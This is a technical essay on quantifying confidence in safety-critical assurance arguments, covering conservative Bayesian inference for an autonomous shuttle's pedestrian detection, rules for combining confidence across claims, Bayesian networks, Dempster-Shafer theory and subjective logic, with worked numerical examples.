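Operating records often show that something failed but not how. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) study how this missing detail affects conservative inference. Their example is a safety monitor that either allows a car's planned manoeuvre or intervenes. Each decision is correct, a false alarm or a miss. The model's unknowns are the probability P of a false alarm and the probability Q of a miss, and the claim puts an upper limit on P + Q.

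The assessor starts with some confidence that P + Q meets an engineering target. The assessor also sets a lower limit, either on the sum alone or on each kind of failure separately. Together with the choice between a record that gives the kind of failure and one that doesn't, this makes four cases, and Salako and Muhammad prove a theorem for each. All four theorems give the lowest possible confidence in the same form:

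```
a × L_good / (a × L_good + (1 − a) × L_bad)
```

Here a is the prior confidence that the system meets the target. L_good is the smallest likelihood of the observed record among systems that meet the target, and L_bad is the largest among systems that break the claimed limit.

The four theorems agree when there are no failures, because there is nothing to classify, but they differ widely after one failure. Suppose the shuttle's detector makes 10,000 decisions and its only error is missing a pedestrian. The assessor has 90% prior confidence that errors of both kinds together occur at most 1 time in 10,000, and wants to claim that they occur at most 1 time in 1,000. The lower limits are 1 in 10 million for each kind of error, or 2 in 10 million for the sum.

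| Theorem | Does the record give the kind of error? | Lower limit on | Confidence in the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | No | The sum | 97.5% |
| 2 | No | Each kind | 97.5% |
| 3 | Yes | The sum | 0% |
| 4 | Yes | Each kind | 88% |

The result is zero because a lower limit on the sum allows a good detector that produces false alarms but never misses anyone. If the assessor puts the whole 90% on such a detector, one miss rules it out as the detector on the shuttle. Only the bad detectors remain, and further testing can't change that. Separate lower limits exclude the detector that never misses, but they still allow one that misses only 1 in 10 million and produces false alarms at nearly 1 in 10,000. To produce the observed record, that detector would need an extremely rare miss and then no false alarms in all the other decisions. The chance of avoiding those false alarms is 37%.

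An assessor who doesn't know the kind of error can't construct this worst case. The 97.5% looks cautious because it is the lowest confidence available for the coarse record, but the same test supports only 88% once someone looks up what happened. The guarantee covers all priors that fit the assessor's statement, given one model and one set of data, but not detail that the data leave out.

The gap can be far larger at the failure rates car makers aim for. In one of Salako and Muhammad's cases, a monitor fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. Restoring 95% confidence takes about 10 trillion more correct decisions when the kind of failure is known and each kind has a lower limit. That is roughly a thousand times as many as when the kind is unknown. The targets are illustrative, and Salako and Muhammad don't convert the results into accidents per mile.

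They also offer a remedy for incomplete records. The assessor works out the lowest confidence for every possible split of the failures into false alarms and misses, then reports the smallest result. For the shuttle, the result is 88% whether the error was a false alarm or a miss, so the assessor can safely report 88% without knowing which it was. If the assessor has a lower limit only on the sum, the remedy gives a confidence of zero, which is safe to report but has no practical use.

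Better records would avoid the problem but are hard to produce. If the monitor brakes and nothing happens, someone has to work out whether the car would have hit anything without braking. Salako and Muhammad assume these judgements are correct. They also limit their results to periods between significant changes to the software or its surroundings.

### A different mix of lighting

Low sun might occur in 2% of encounters during a summer test and 10% in winter service. The shuttle's miss rate would be 0.00052 in the test and 0.0013 in service. It would have a 59% chance of completing 1,000 test encounters without a miss, after which the assessor would report 95.7% confidence in a miss-rate limit that the shuttle would exceed in winter. The inference is about the miss rate in the test, and neither the prior nor the likelihood accounts for the change of season.

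Zhao and colleagues deal with a change of this kind by asking how confident the assessor is that the new conditions are no worse than the old. Their cars have driven 69 million miles in one city without a fatality, just enough for 95% confidence there, and then move to another. The table also applies their formula to a shuttle that has completed 830 encounters without a miss and moves to a new route:

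| Confidence that the new place is no worse | Extra miles for the cars | Extra encounters for the shuttle |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | None | None |
| 99% | 19 million | About 240 |
| 80% | 170 million | About 2,190 |

At 80%, the shuttle needs more testing on the new route than it did on the first. The assessor had 90% confidence in an engineering target for the first route, but for the new one has only a weaker basis, a comparison between two places. This method gives little help with the move from summer to winter, because the assessor has good reason to think that the new conditions are worse.

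In *Why Black-Box Bayesian Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles is Problematic*, Popov (2025) argues that assessors should stop using a single accident rate. Popov's model has a separate rate for each operating condition and a probability distribution over the mix of conditions, and it uses driving data to update both. A conference talk, *Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Popov, 2026), gives an example with five conditions and 500 miles without an accident. The expected accident rate falls in every condition, but the most dangerous condition accounts for 25% of the miles driven, compared with 10% in the prior. With the talk's figures, the expected overall rate rises from 2.29 to 2.45 accidents per 1,000 miles. An assessor who recorded only "500 miles, no accidents" would have concluded that the cars were safer than expected.

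In the same contrived example, conservative Bayesian inference with a single rate is slightly more optimistic than Popov's model when there are no accidents. After two accidents in 500 miles, it is so pessimistic that Popov considers it hardly useful. Salako and Muhammad reply that the results would have been conservative if the inference had included the operating conditions. Both sides agree that a worst case over priors can't make up for a model that omits the states that matter. The reply doesn't address the complaint about pessimism, and the shuttle's fall from 95.7% to 2.4% after one miss suggests that the complaint is fair.

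Each rate needs its own evidence, and 1,000 summer encounters would include only about 20 in low sun. At its miss rate of 1 in 100, the shuttle has an 82% chance of missing nobody in 20 encounters, so a result with no misses means very little. Engineers could test in low sun more often than it occurs in service and then reweight the results to correct for the difference. Betschinske and colleagues consider this promising in principle, but they found no study that had used it to justify a specific reduction in road testing. One obstacle is describing how often every relevant combination of road, weather and traffic occurs. Pooling data from many vehicles would also help, provided that each vehicle's estimate uses its own mix of conditions, because a shuttle that drives west every evening will meet more low sun than the fleet average.

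If the engineers have only an overall test result, they can use a cruder bound. Suppose no lighting state is more than r times as common in service as it was in the test. Then, if the miss rate within each state stays the same, the overall miss rate in service is at most r times the rate in the test. Low sun goes from 2% in the test to 10% in service, so r is 5, and the test has to support a limit of 1 in 5,000 instead of 1 in 1,000. With the same 90% prior confidence, that takes about 7,470 encounters without a miss instead of 830. If the test included no low sun, r is infinite and no number of encounters without a miss is enough.

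## How is confidence passed up an argument as a probability?

After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the assessor used conservative Bayesian inference to reach 95.7% confidence in G2, the claim that the shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians. The decision to put the shuttle on the road depends on the top claim, G1, which rests on both G2 and G3, the claim that the shuttle stops in time for pedestrians it detects. Suppose the assessor is 98% confident in G3. To get a probability for G1, the assessor needs a rule for combining these two external probabilities. In a large argument, the assessor needs such a rule at every step.

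The calculation starts with the evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish a measured claim about what the evidence is from a useful claim about what it means. Here, "The shuttle missed nobody in 1,000 test encounters" is the measured claim, and it supports G2, the useful claim. The assessor estimates the probability that the useful claim is true, given the measured one. A step may also have a side claim, a condition for the reasoning to be sound, such as "the tested software is the version that will run on the route". The assessor multiplies the result by the confidence in the side claim. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, the assessor is 80% confident in a subclaim, multiplies by 0.95 for the inference and by 0.9 for the side claim, and gets 68.4%.

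The starting estimates are largely judgement. Barrett and colleagues suggest having language models play the experts in a Delphi process, a structured way of pooling expert estimates. This is meant to make the estimates more reproducible, but they could still be wrong.

### Multiplying confidence and adding doubt

Bloomfield and Rushby (2022), in *Assessing Confidence with Assurance 2.0*, proposed two simple rules for a claim that rests on several subclaims. If c is the confidence in a subclaim and d = 1 − c is the doubt, the rules are

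```
product:         confidence in parent = c1 × c2 × ... × cn
sum of doubts:   doubt in parent ≤ d1 + d2 + ... + dn
```

For G1, the product is 0.957 × 0.98, or 93.8%, which is exact if G2 and G3 are independent. The doubts add up to 6.3%, so the second rule gives at least 93.7%. This lower bound holds even if G2 and G3 are dependent, because the chance that at least one of them is false can't exceed the sum of their individual chances.

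The two rules give much lower figures when the doubts are larger or more numerous. Barrett and colleagues tried them on part of a safety case about the misuse of advanced AI for cyberattacks. The claim was that the developer could detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the AI offline within seven days. It rested on three subclaims:

- Monitoring detects every new attack within one day.
- The developer updates the safety case within five days of detection.
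- The developer takes the AI offline within one day of the top claim becoming false.

Each subclaim had its own evidence and side claim, and another side claim covered the combination of the subclaims, for a total of seven components. With illustrative confidence figures of 60% to 90%, the product rule gave an overall confidence of 17%. The doubts added up to 150%, so the sum-of-doubts method gave a confidence of zero.

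If confidence were equal in all seven components, each would need 99.3% under either rule for the overall figure to reach 95%. It is hard to see how anyone could be that confident monitoring will catch every new attack within a day. Whole safety cases are much larger than this fragment. The six published arguments listed in *A Scalability Analysis of Quantitative Confidence Assessment Methods for Assurance Cases* (Diemert and Weber, 2026) contain an average of 110 items of evidence. If an argument needed all 110 and had no other source of doubt, the product rule would require 99.95% confidence in each item to reach 95% overall.

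Barrett and colleagues point out that a more thorough case tends to score lower, because every added claim with any doubt reduces overall confidence. They found the figures more useful for deciding what to work on next. In their example, refuting a doubt about slow detection raises overall confidence from 17% to 25%, while refuting one about managers delaying the shutdown raises it only to 20%.

Bloomfield and Rushby no longer recommend either rule for general use. They object that the results are always very low at the top of an argument and hardly depend on how the argument works.

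### A different rule for each kind of step

Their newer method starts from why a claim has several subclaims. It treats doubt in a claim as the total probability of the scenarios in which the claim is false, and estimates how much of that doubt the subclaims together remove. Assessors use it only after judging the argument logically sound and every subclaim true.

Sometimes the subclaims offer diverse support for the same conclusion. In Bloomfield and Rushby's example, engineers want to show that a program has no unreachable code, which normally never runs but might do so after a fault. Testing gives 95% confidence, and static analysis, which examines the program without running it, gives 90%. If the two methods fail independently, the doubts multiply:

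```
doubt = 0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005      confidence = 99.5%
```

The assessor is 90% confident in the side claim that the two methods are diverse and independent enough. Multiplying the combined 99.5% by 0.9 gives 89.5%, which is less than the 95% from testing alone. The added evidence lowers confidence because the multiplication assumes zero confidence in the conclusion if the side claim is false. But if the methods merely share some weaknesses, testing should still support the conclusion with about 95% confidence. Including that case gives 0.9 × 0.995 + 0.1 × 0.95, or about 99%.

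In a partitioned step, each subclaim covers a separate part of the problem, such as one hazard or one operating condition. Confidence in the parent is then a weighted sum:

```
confidence in parent = w1 × c1 + w2 × c2 + ... + wn × cn      (weights add up to 1)
```

Bloomfield and Rushby give 60% of the weight to one hazard occurring alone, 30% to another occurring alone, and 10% to everything else. With confidence of 90%, 95% and 80% in the three subclaims, the weighted sum is 90.5%. Multiplying by 99% confidence that the parts are separate and complete gives 89.6%.

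Cumulative steps build on one another, like detecting an attack, then updating the safety case, then taking the AI offline. The assessor multiplies confidence in the first subclaim by confidence in the second *given the first*, and so on. Bloomfield and Rushby note that the cyber-misuse subclaims already have this conditional form, so the product rule is exactly right for them. The low result in that trial therefore came from the assumed inputs, not the rule.

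The last case is containment, where one subclaim removes all the doubt that another removes, and more. The weaker subclaim adds no confidence, so the parent gets the higher of the two confidence figures. Few authors would build an argument this way on purpose, but taking the higher figure is also a cautious choice when they can't show that diverse evidence is independent.

It is one of the Fréchet bounds, which limit a combined probability when nobody knows how the claims depend on each other. For two claims with confidence a and b:

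```
both needed:     max(0, a + b − 1)  ≤  P(A and B)  ≤  min(a, b)
either enough:   max(a, b)          ≤  P(A or B)   ≤  min(1, a + b)
```

G1 needs both G2 and G3, so confidence in it lies between 93.7% and 95.7%, and the dependence between them hardly matters. Dependence matters much more for two weak pieces of diverse evidence. With 49% confidence in each, the combined confidence is 74% if they are independent, but it could be anywhere from 49% to 98% if they are not. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest trying different assumptions about the dependence and looking into it further if the results differ significantly.

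They also apply all the rules to one set of subclaims, with confidence of 90%, 85% and 80%:

| Rule | Confidence in parent |
|---|---|
| Sum of doubts | 55% |
| Product | 61.2% |
| Cumulative, with conditional confidence of 89% and 95% in the later subclaims | 76.1% |
| Partitioned, equal weights | 85% |
| Partitioned, weights of 50%, 30% and 20% | 86.5% |
| Containment | 90% |
| Diverse support | 99.7% |

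The doubt ranges from 45% to 0.3% depending on the rule, a factor of 150. Picking the wrong rule can therefore cause a larger error than misjudging the evidence by a few percentage points, so the choice of rule needs its own justification.

### Which weights should the states have?

Bloomfield and Rushby include operating conditions among the uses of the partitioned rule, so it is the natural rule for the shuttle's lighting states. Suppose each state has a subclaim that the miss rate in that state is no higher than the figure used so far. The assessor's confidence is 0.99 for daylight and 0.95 for night, but only 0.20 for low sun, where the engineers have done few tests.

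The result depends on what the weights represent. Bloomfield and Rushby define a weight as a partition's share of the "concerns or risks, depending on the claim", which leaves the assessor a choice. Two obvious candidates are the share of encounters (exposure) and the share of misses (risk):

| Lighting | Confidence in subclaim | Share of encounters | Share of misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.99 | 70% | 9% |
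| Night | 0.95 | 25% | 30% |
| Low sun | 0.20 | 5% | 61% |
| **Weighted confidence** | | **94%** | **50%** |

Both calculations are correct. The 94% is the probability that the next encounter takes place in a lighting state whose subclaim is true, and the 50% is the expected share of the estimated misses that fall in such states. Neither is the probability that the shuttle meets its requirement.

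Weighting by exposure can hide a rare, dangerous state. If new tests raised confidence in the low-sun subclaim from 0.20 to 0.90, the exposure-weighted figure would rise by only 3.5 percentage points, while the risk-weighted figure would rise by 43. An engineer using the exposure-weighted figure to plan tests would see little reason to include low sun.

Weighting by risk avoids this problem but is partly circular, because the weights come from the miss rates that the subclaims are about. If the shuttle actually misses 2 in 100 pedestrians in low sun, that state accounts for 76% of misses, and the weighted confidence falls from 50% to 38%. It makes sense to try several values for the weight that affects the result most, because the assessor knows less about it than about the others.

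Both sets of weights have a more basic problem. The partitioned rule applies the law of total probability, which requires that exactly one of the alternatives occurs. A single encounter meets this requirement because it takes place in daylight, at night or in low sun, but over a year of service the shuttle will meet all three.

### Claims that must hold in every state

The claim that the shuttle stays within the stated miss rate in *every* lighting state is false if any subclaim is false, so confidence in it can't exceed 20%, the confidence in the low-sun subclaim. The Fréchet bounds put this confidence between 14% and 20%, and the product rule gives 19%. A weighted average of 94% or 50% is wrong for this claim, whatever the weights.

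Bloomfield and Rushby would reject a subclaim with 20% confidence before calculating anything. This is also their main reply to the counterexamples in Graydon and Holloway (2016), *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*. But averaging is still a problem when confidence in every subclaim is fairly high. With 90% confidence in the low-sun subclaim, the exposure-weighted average is 97.5%, while confidence that all three subclaims are true is between 84% and 90%.

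The shuttle's actual requirement is different again, because it limits the average miss rate. If all three subclaims are true, the average is at most 0.82 in 1,000 and the shuttle passes. It could also pass if the low-sun subclaim is narrowly false, since the low-sun rate can reach 1.36 in 100 before the average exceeds the limit. To work out confidence in the requirement, the assessor needs to know how far each miss rate might be from its estimate. The engineers should then average the possible miss rates inside the argument, as internal probabilities, instead of averaging confidence in the subclaims.

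Nešić, Nyberg and Gallina (2021), in *A probabilistic model of belief in safety cases*, built a model for arguments that need all their premises. By the law of total probability, belief in a conclusion is a sum over every combination of true and false premises. They keep only the term in which all the premises are true and the inference rule is sound, on the grounds that the others should be very small. Dropping those terms gives a lower limit:

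```
belief in conclusion ≥ P(conclusion follows, if the rule and all premises hold)
                       × belief in the inference rule
                       × belief in premise 1 × ... × belief in premise n
```

The first factor is 1 when the premises fit the inference rule and close to zero if evidence is missing or contradicts the claim. The model treats premises as independent once the evidence is known. Without that assumption, the true belief could fall below this "lower limit", as far as the sum-of-doubts bound.

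They tested the model on an argument that a system is acceptably safe because its developers have identified the significant hazards and adequately mitigated each one:

| Argument | Belief in the top claim |
|---|---|
| 2 hazards, all with evidence | 0.81 |
| 20 hazards, all with evidence | 0.56 |
| 20 hazards, evidence missing for one | 0.057 |

Nešić and colleagues defend the collapse in the last row, even though 19 hazards still have good evidence, because the argument's definition of safety requires adequate mitigation of every hazard. Likewise, good performance in daylight can't compensate for failure in low sun if the claim covers every lighting state.

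The fall from 0.81 to 0.56 is harder to use in a decision, because a long list of hazards may mean either that the system is dangerous or that the analysts were thorough. Nešić and colleagues accept that the threshold for approval must depend on the system's complexity, and suggest deriving a baseline from the safety case of a system already known to be safe. They leave a method for setting the threshold to future work.

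### When claims share a cause

All these rules need a separate judgement about dependence. A Bayesian belief network includes that judgement in the calculation through its arrows and probability tables. It is like the network on the taxiing aircraft, but without the repetition at every time step. In a network for a safety argument, the variables are typically claims that may be true or false.

Suppose the shuttle's engineers support G2 with a track test and a simulation. The assessor has 5% doubt about the test and 10% about the simulation, so independence would give a combined doubt of 0.5%. But both use the same models of pedestrians, and there is a 4% chance that these are so unrealistic that neither result is valid. The network has an arrow from "pedestrian models realistic" to each of the two results:

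| Pedestrian models | Probability | Test invalid | Simulation invalid | Both invalid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | 96% | 1.04% | 6.25% | 0.065% |
| Unrealistic | 4% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Overall | 100% | 5% | 10% | 4.06% |

The combined doubt is eight times the figure calculated by assuming independence. Further simulations with the same pedestrian models could not bring it below 4%, so the engineers would do better to check the models against real pedestrians.

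When an argument needs both results, however, a shared cause raises the chance that both are valid from 85.5%, the figure if they were independent, to 89.1%, because the failures tend to coincide. An assessor who assumes independence is therefore too optimistic about diverse support but too cautious about a claim that needs both results.

Bloomfield and Rushby work through an example network that models software testing. Engineers derive both the software and the test oracle, which decides whether each test result is right, from the same specification. A mistake in the specification can therefore introduce errors into both, and incorrect software may pass its tests. The network can also be used in reverse to find the probability that the software is correct given that it passed.

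In their results, incorrect software passes 33% of the time. This falls to 13% if the engineers first require strong confidence that the specification is testable. The exercise points to the oracle, which the original argument had assumed to be correct, as a weak spot. Bloomfield and Rushby say the probabilities were "plucked from the air" and matter less than the relationships between them.

However, the published results of 33% and 13% don't follow from the published table. In the table, incorrect software has a 30% chance of passing when the oracle is also bad, which would make the results 14% and 8%. The published results require a chance of about 86%. Better specifications still help in both versions, but this one entry changes the first result by a factor of more than two, and a reviewer would have to redo the calculation to notice.

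Software can't build a network like this from the argument alone, because safety arguments don't normally show shared causes. An earlier method by Denney, Pai and Habli generates a network automatically, with an arrow from each subclaim to its parent. Bloomfield and Rushby think this method has the complexity of a Bayesian network without its main benefit. They recommend using the simpler rules by default, and a hand-built network for steps whose subclaims have complicated dependencies.

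### Filling in the tables

The table for a claim that depends on n true-or-false claims needs a probability for each of their 2^n combinations, which means 8 for three lighting states and more than a million for 20 hazards. Many entries are also hard to judge, such as the chance that a system is safe when hazards 3 and 11 are unmitigated but the others are under control.

Nešić and colleagues also run their model as a Bayesian network, but they avoid this work by entering 1 for the combination in which everything is true and 0 for all the others. Assessors then supply only their beliefs in the inference rules and in any claims the argument doesn't develop further. A rule gets 1 if it has a formal proof, or if a standard prescribes it and the case argues compliance with that standard. For the step from evidence to a claim, Nešić and colleagues suggest drawing on published studies of how well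 reviews and tests find faults. In their example, they chose 0.90 for review, 0.95 for testing and 0.99 for formal verification so that the top-level belief would be similar to that of earlier methods. The 0.81 is therefore a starting point for comparisons, not an independent estimate of safety.

Another shortcut is a "noisy-AND" table. It starts from the probability that the parent claim is true when all its subclaims are, and reduces this by a set amount for each false subclaim. In a method by Hobbs and Lloyd, the assessor chooses one weight per subclaim, an allowance for remaining doubt, and whether the subclaims are all needed or are alternatives. For n subclaims, that makes n + 2 choices instead of 2^n, so the 20 hazards need 22. The saving depends on the assumption that each subclaim affects the parent separately.

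Diemert and Weber estimate that applying Hobbs and Lloyd's method to a whole argument of about 350 claims and items of evidence would take up to 971 decisions, or about 480 if default settings were good enough for four steps in five. They estimate that the 480 decisions would take 14 hours, assuming five minutes to judge each item of evidence and 30 seconds for every other decision, figures they chose by intuition. About 11 of the 14 hours would be spent judging the evidence, which the simpler rules would also require. The estimate assumes the argument is a plain tree, so it leaves out the work of finding shared causes and adding them to the network.

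### How much confidence is enough?

A confidence figure for the top claim doesn't settle whether to run the shuttle. As with shuttle B earlier, the risk also depends on what happens if the claim is false, and Bloomfield and Rushby include a formula for this:

```
overall risk = P(argument right) × risk if right + P(argument wrong) × risk if wrong
```

Suppose the shuttle misses 0.82 in 1,000 pedestrians if the argument about detection is right and 10 in 1,000 if it is wrong. With 95% confidence in the argument, the expected miss rate is 1.28 in 1,000, which is over the limit of 1 in 1,000. The assessor would need about 98% confidence to meet the limit. If the shuttle would miss only 2 in 1,000 when the argument is wrong, 85% would be enough.

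## How can an argument state ignorance separately from disbelief?

A confidence figure such as 50% doesn't show how much evidence lies behind it. Suppose an assessor considers the claim that the shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians at dusk. The assessor might reasonably write 50% if two careful test campaigns had produced opposite results, or if nobody had tested the shuttle at dusk. The engineers would need to find out why the campaigns disagreed in the first case, and to run a first test in the second.

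Writing 50% for "no evidence" can also distort later steps. Suppose a track test gives 95% confidence in G2, and the assessor writes 50% for a simulation that nobody has run yet. The rule for diverse support multiplies the doubts (0.05 × 0.5 = 0.025), so confidence in G2 rises to 97.5% without any new evidence.

A distribution over miss rates, as in Bayesian inference, avoids the problem but is awkward to propagate through an argument with dozens of claims. Dempster-Shafer theory and subjective logic instead assign each claim an explicit share of ignorance.

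### Evidence for a group of states

Dempster-Shafer theory grew out of Arthur Dempster's work on statistical inference and a 1976 book by Glenn Shafer. In an example from Shafer, Betty, a witness who is reliable with probability 0.9, reports that a limb has fallen on a car. The report is true if she is reliable, and may still be true if she is not. It therefore justifies a belief of 0.9 that a limb fell and a belief of zero that none did. A single probability of 0.9 that a limb fell would assign the remaining 0.1 to "no limb fell", although Betty has given no reason to think so.

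The theory represents evidence as "mass", which adds up to one. Probability theory divides everything among individual states, but mass can also go to a set of states when the evidence doesn't distinguish between them. Each set of states A then has two measures:

```
belief(A)       = total mass of the sets that lie entirely inside A
plausibility(A) = total mass of the sets that overlap A
                = 1 − belief(not A)
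```

Suppose a reading from a light sensor on the shuttle assigns a mass of 0.6 to daylight, 0.2 to night, 0.1 to "night or low sun" and 0.1 to "any lighting".

| Lighting | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Daylight | 0.6 | 0.7 |
| Night | 0.2 | 0.4 |
| Low sun | 0 | 0.2 |
| Night or low sun | 0.3 | 0.4 |

No evidence points specifically to low sun, so its belief is zero. But a fifth of the evidence is compatible with it, so low sun remains possible. The expected miss rate is 0.37 in 1,000 if each share of mass goes to the safest state in its set, and 2.3 in 1,000 if it goes to the most dangerous. The limit lies between these two rates, so the shuttle should slow down or gather more evidence.

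Shafer gives the masses a meaning by comparing evidence to a coded message. Someone picks a code at random with known probabilities, and the recipient sees the message but doesn't know which code was used. In the shuttle's case, the message would mean "daylight" under codes with a total probability of 0.6, "night or low sun" under codes with a probability of 0.1, and so on. The miss-rate calculation above instead treats beliefs as lower bounds on a set of possible probabilities, which Shafer regards as a different theory. Anyone who uses belief functions in an argument should therefore define what the numbers mean.

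Dempster's rule combines two pieces of evidence. It multiplies every mass from the first by every mass from the second and gives each product to the states that the two sets have in common:

```
m(A) = 1/(1 − k) × sum of m1(B) × m2(C) over all B and C whose overlap is A
```

Here k is the sum of the products for pairs of sets that share no elements. It measures the conflict between the sources, and dividing by 1 − k makes the remaining masses add up to one again.

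Suppose the low-contrast alarm then fires, which puts a mass of 0.8 on "night or low sun" and 0.2 on "any lighting". The conflict is 0.48, because the sensor mostly supported daylight. Belief in "night or low sun" rises from 0.3 to 0.73, and the plausibility of low sun rises from 0.2 to 0.38. Belief in low sun stays at zero, since neither source can distinguish it from night. The earlier hidden Markov model gave low sun a 51% chance after an alarm because it also used the alarm's firing rate in each state. Engineers who can defend those rates should use them, because assigning mass to a group of states leaves them out.

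The rule also requires what Shafer calls "entirely distinct bodies of evidence". If the light sensor and the camera are behind the same dirty window, combining their evidence counts the dirt's effect twice. Likewise, if an engineer enters the same test report twice, assigning a mass of 0.6 to a claim each time, belief in the claim rises from 0.6 to 0.84.

### When two sources disagree

Lotfi Zadeh's counterexample to Dempster's rule involves two doctors with the same patient. *Zadeh Example* gives a version in which one doctor assigns 0.99 to meningitis and 0.01 to a brain tumour, while the other assigns 0.99 to concussion and 0.01 to a brain tumour. Dempster's rule makes the tumour certain, although both doctors consider it very unlikely. The conflict is 0.9999, and the rule scales the remaining 0.0001, which is all assigned to the tumour, up to 1.

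The same mistake could occur with the shuttle. Suppose one sensor gives daylight 0.99 and night 0.01, while another gives low sun 0.99 and night 0.01. Combining them with the rule makes night certain, with a miss rate of exactly 1 in 1,000. The shuttle would count as just within its limit, although one sensor assigns 0.99 to a miss rate ten times higher.

*On the Behavior of Dempster's Rule of Combination* concludes from an example of its own that the rule can't manage conflict between sources, and recommends a different rule. Defenders of Dempster's rule blame the inputs. The first sensor rules out low sun by putting no mass on it or on any set that contains it. The second rules out daylight in the same way, so night is the only state left. Bayes' rule would give the same result from likelihoods with the same zeros.

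Since no real sensor is perfect, one remedy is to discount each source by its reliability. *Theory of belief functions* (Martin, 2010) gives a formula that multiplies each mass by the source's reliability and assigns the remainder to "any". If each of the shuttle's sensors has a 1% chance of being broken, belief in night falls from 100% to 1.5%, and daylight and low sun get 49% each.

*Zadeh Example* follows Rolf Haenni's argument that the fault lies in the model. The paper assumes that each doctor considered only two diseases and that at least one of them is right. The combination then puts 98% of the mass on "meningitis or concussion" and gives a tumour a plausibility of only 2%. The corresponding result for the shuttle is "daylight or low sun", which is a good reason to slow down. Both remedies give sensible answers, but someone has to choose one before the sensors disagree. Software that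 uses Dempster's rule should also report the conflict k, because the combined masses no longer show it.

*A Model for Safety Case Confidence Assessment* (Guiochet, Do Hoang and Kaaniche, 2015) applies the theory to arguments in GSN. It divides each claim's mass between confidence and uncertainty and fixes disbelief at zero. If claim A rests on evidence B, confidence in A is confidence in B multiplied by confidence in the step from B to A. If two independent items of evidence with confidence of 0.5 and 0.75 support a claim, and confidence in each step is 1, confidence in the claim is 0.875.

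In this model an untested claim has zero confidence, so it can't strengthen an argument as the imaginary simulation did. But because the model fixes disbelief at zero, it can't record evidence against a claim as disbelief. The low-sun report shows that the shuttle's miss rate in that state is 1 in 100, which exceeds 1 in 1,000. The model could record this only as low confidence, just as it would if nobody had done the test.

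### Belief, disbelief and the rest

Subjective logic, developed by Audun Jøsang, keeps all three shares. An opinion consists of belief b, disbelief d and uncertainty u, together with the base rate a, which is the probability the claim would have without any evidence, often 0.5. The expected probability of the claim is

```
E = b + a × u
```

Assessors can form an opinion from counts. They add the r observations in favour, the s observations against and a prior weight W, usually 2, to get a total n. Each share is then a fraction of n:

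```
n = r + s + W
b = r / n      d = s / n      u = W / n
```

| Observations | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty | Expected probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 1 for, 1 against | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 50 for, 50 against | 0.49 | 0.49 | 0.02 | 0.50 |
| 50 for, none against | 0.96 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.98 |

The first three rows have the same expected probability, and only the other columns distinguish no evidence from balanced evidence.

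Each opinion corresponds to a Beta distribution, a probability distribution on the range from 0 to 1, with parameters r + aW and s + (1 − a)W. With no observations and the usual settings, this distribution is the flat prior used in Bayesian inference. With 50 observations on each side, it has a narrow peak, with 95% of its probability between about 0.40 and 0.60. An opinion calculated from counts therefore contains the same information as a Bayesian update, in a form that is easier to read and combine.

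An author can easily attach such an opinion to the wrong claim. After 1,000 encounters without a miss, the formula gives a belief of 0.998 and an uncertainty of 0.002 for the claim that the shuttle will detect the next pedestrian. For G2, the claim that the shuttle misses no more than 1 in 1,000, the same flat prior gives only 63% confidence. Attaching the 0.998 to G2 confuses an internal probability with an external one.

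### Combining opinions

Subjective logic has a form of multiplication for claims that need two independent subclaims. Suppose the opinions, written as (belief, disbelief, uncertainty), are (0.80, 0.05, 0.15) on G2 and (0.90, 0, 0.10) on G3. With base rates of 0.5, their conjunction is (0.79, 0.05, 0.16). The expected probabilities multiply as under the product rule, giving 0.875 × 0.95 = 0.83, but the combined opinion also shows that most of the remaining doubt is ignorance, which more testing could reduce. A matching operator covers claims that need only one of several subclaims.

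Fusion combines opinions from several sources about the same claim. Cumulative fusion adds their observation counts, so two independent sources with 50 observations each in favour give the same opinion as one source with 100. A source with no evidence, such as a simulation that nobody ran, changes nothing. Two sources with opposite evidence give high belief and high disbelief, so the conflict stays visible. Averaging fusion is meant for dependent sources. If two sources rely on the same 50 observations, the fused opinion is the same as each source's own.

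Deduction takes a claim from a premise. It needs an opinion on the claim if the premise is true and another if the premise is false. Herd, Zacchi and Burton (2024), in *A deductive approach to safety assurance*, describe it as a translation of the law of total probability:

```
P(claim) = P(premise) × P(claim if premise true)
         + P(not premise) × P(claim if premise false)
```

The second term covers what multiplication alone leaves out, namely how likely the claim is when its support fails.

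*Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments* uses these operators to turn a whole GSN diagram into a calculation. Every goal, item of evidence and assumption gets an opinion, and every arrow gets a pair of conditional opinions that justify the step. The worked example has a top claim that needs two subclaims. The first rests on two redundant lines of support, one of which has no evidence yet. The second needs only one of two alternative safety measures to work. The paper's summary table swaps the labels of the strategies for these two subclaims, but its text and calculations match this description.

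| Element | Belief | Disbelief | Uncertainty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidence for the first line of support | 0.90 | 0 | 0.10 |
| First line of support | 0.86 | 0 | 0.14 |
| Second line of support (no evidence) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| **First subclaim, by fusion** | 0.82 | 0 | 0.18 |
| Evidence for measure A | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Measure A works | 0.76 | 0.10 | 0.14 |
| Evidence for measure B | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
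| Measure B works | 0.57 | 0.30 | 0.13 |
| **Second subclaim, either measure enough** | 0.85 | 0.05 | 0.10 |
| **Top claim, given its assumption** | 0.74 | 0.05 | 0.21 |

Every step has a belief of 0.95 and an uncertainty of 0.05 when its premise is true, so even perfect evidence gives the top claim a belief of only 0.86. With no evidence, the top claim is completely uncertain. A reviewer can see from the last row that the argument is weak mainly because evidence is missing, since only 5% of the total counts against the claim.

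That 5% depends on the example's questionable choice to assign full disbelief to the conclusion if a premise is false. This makes sense when the premise is a necessary part of the claim, but less sense when it is evidence. A worthless braking test report doesn't show that the shuttle can't brake, so full uncertainty would be a better conditional opinion here. Measure B's opinion would then change from (0.57, 0.30, 0.13) to about (0.62, 0, 0.38).

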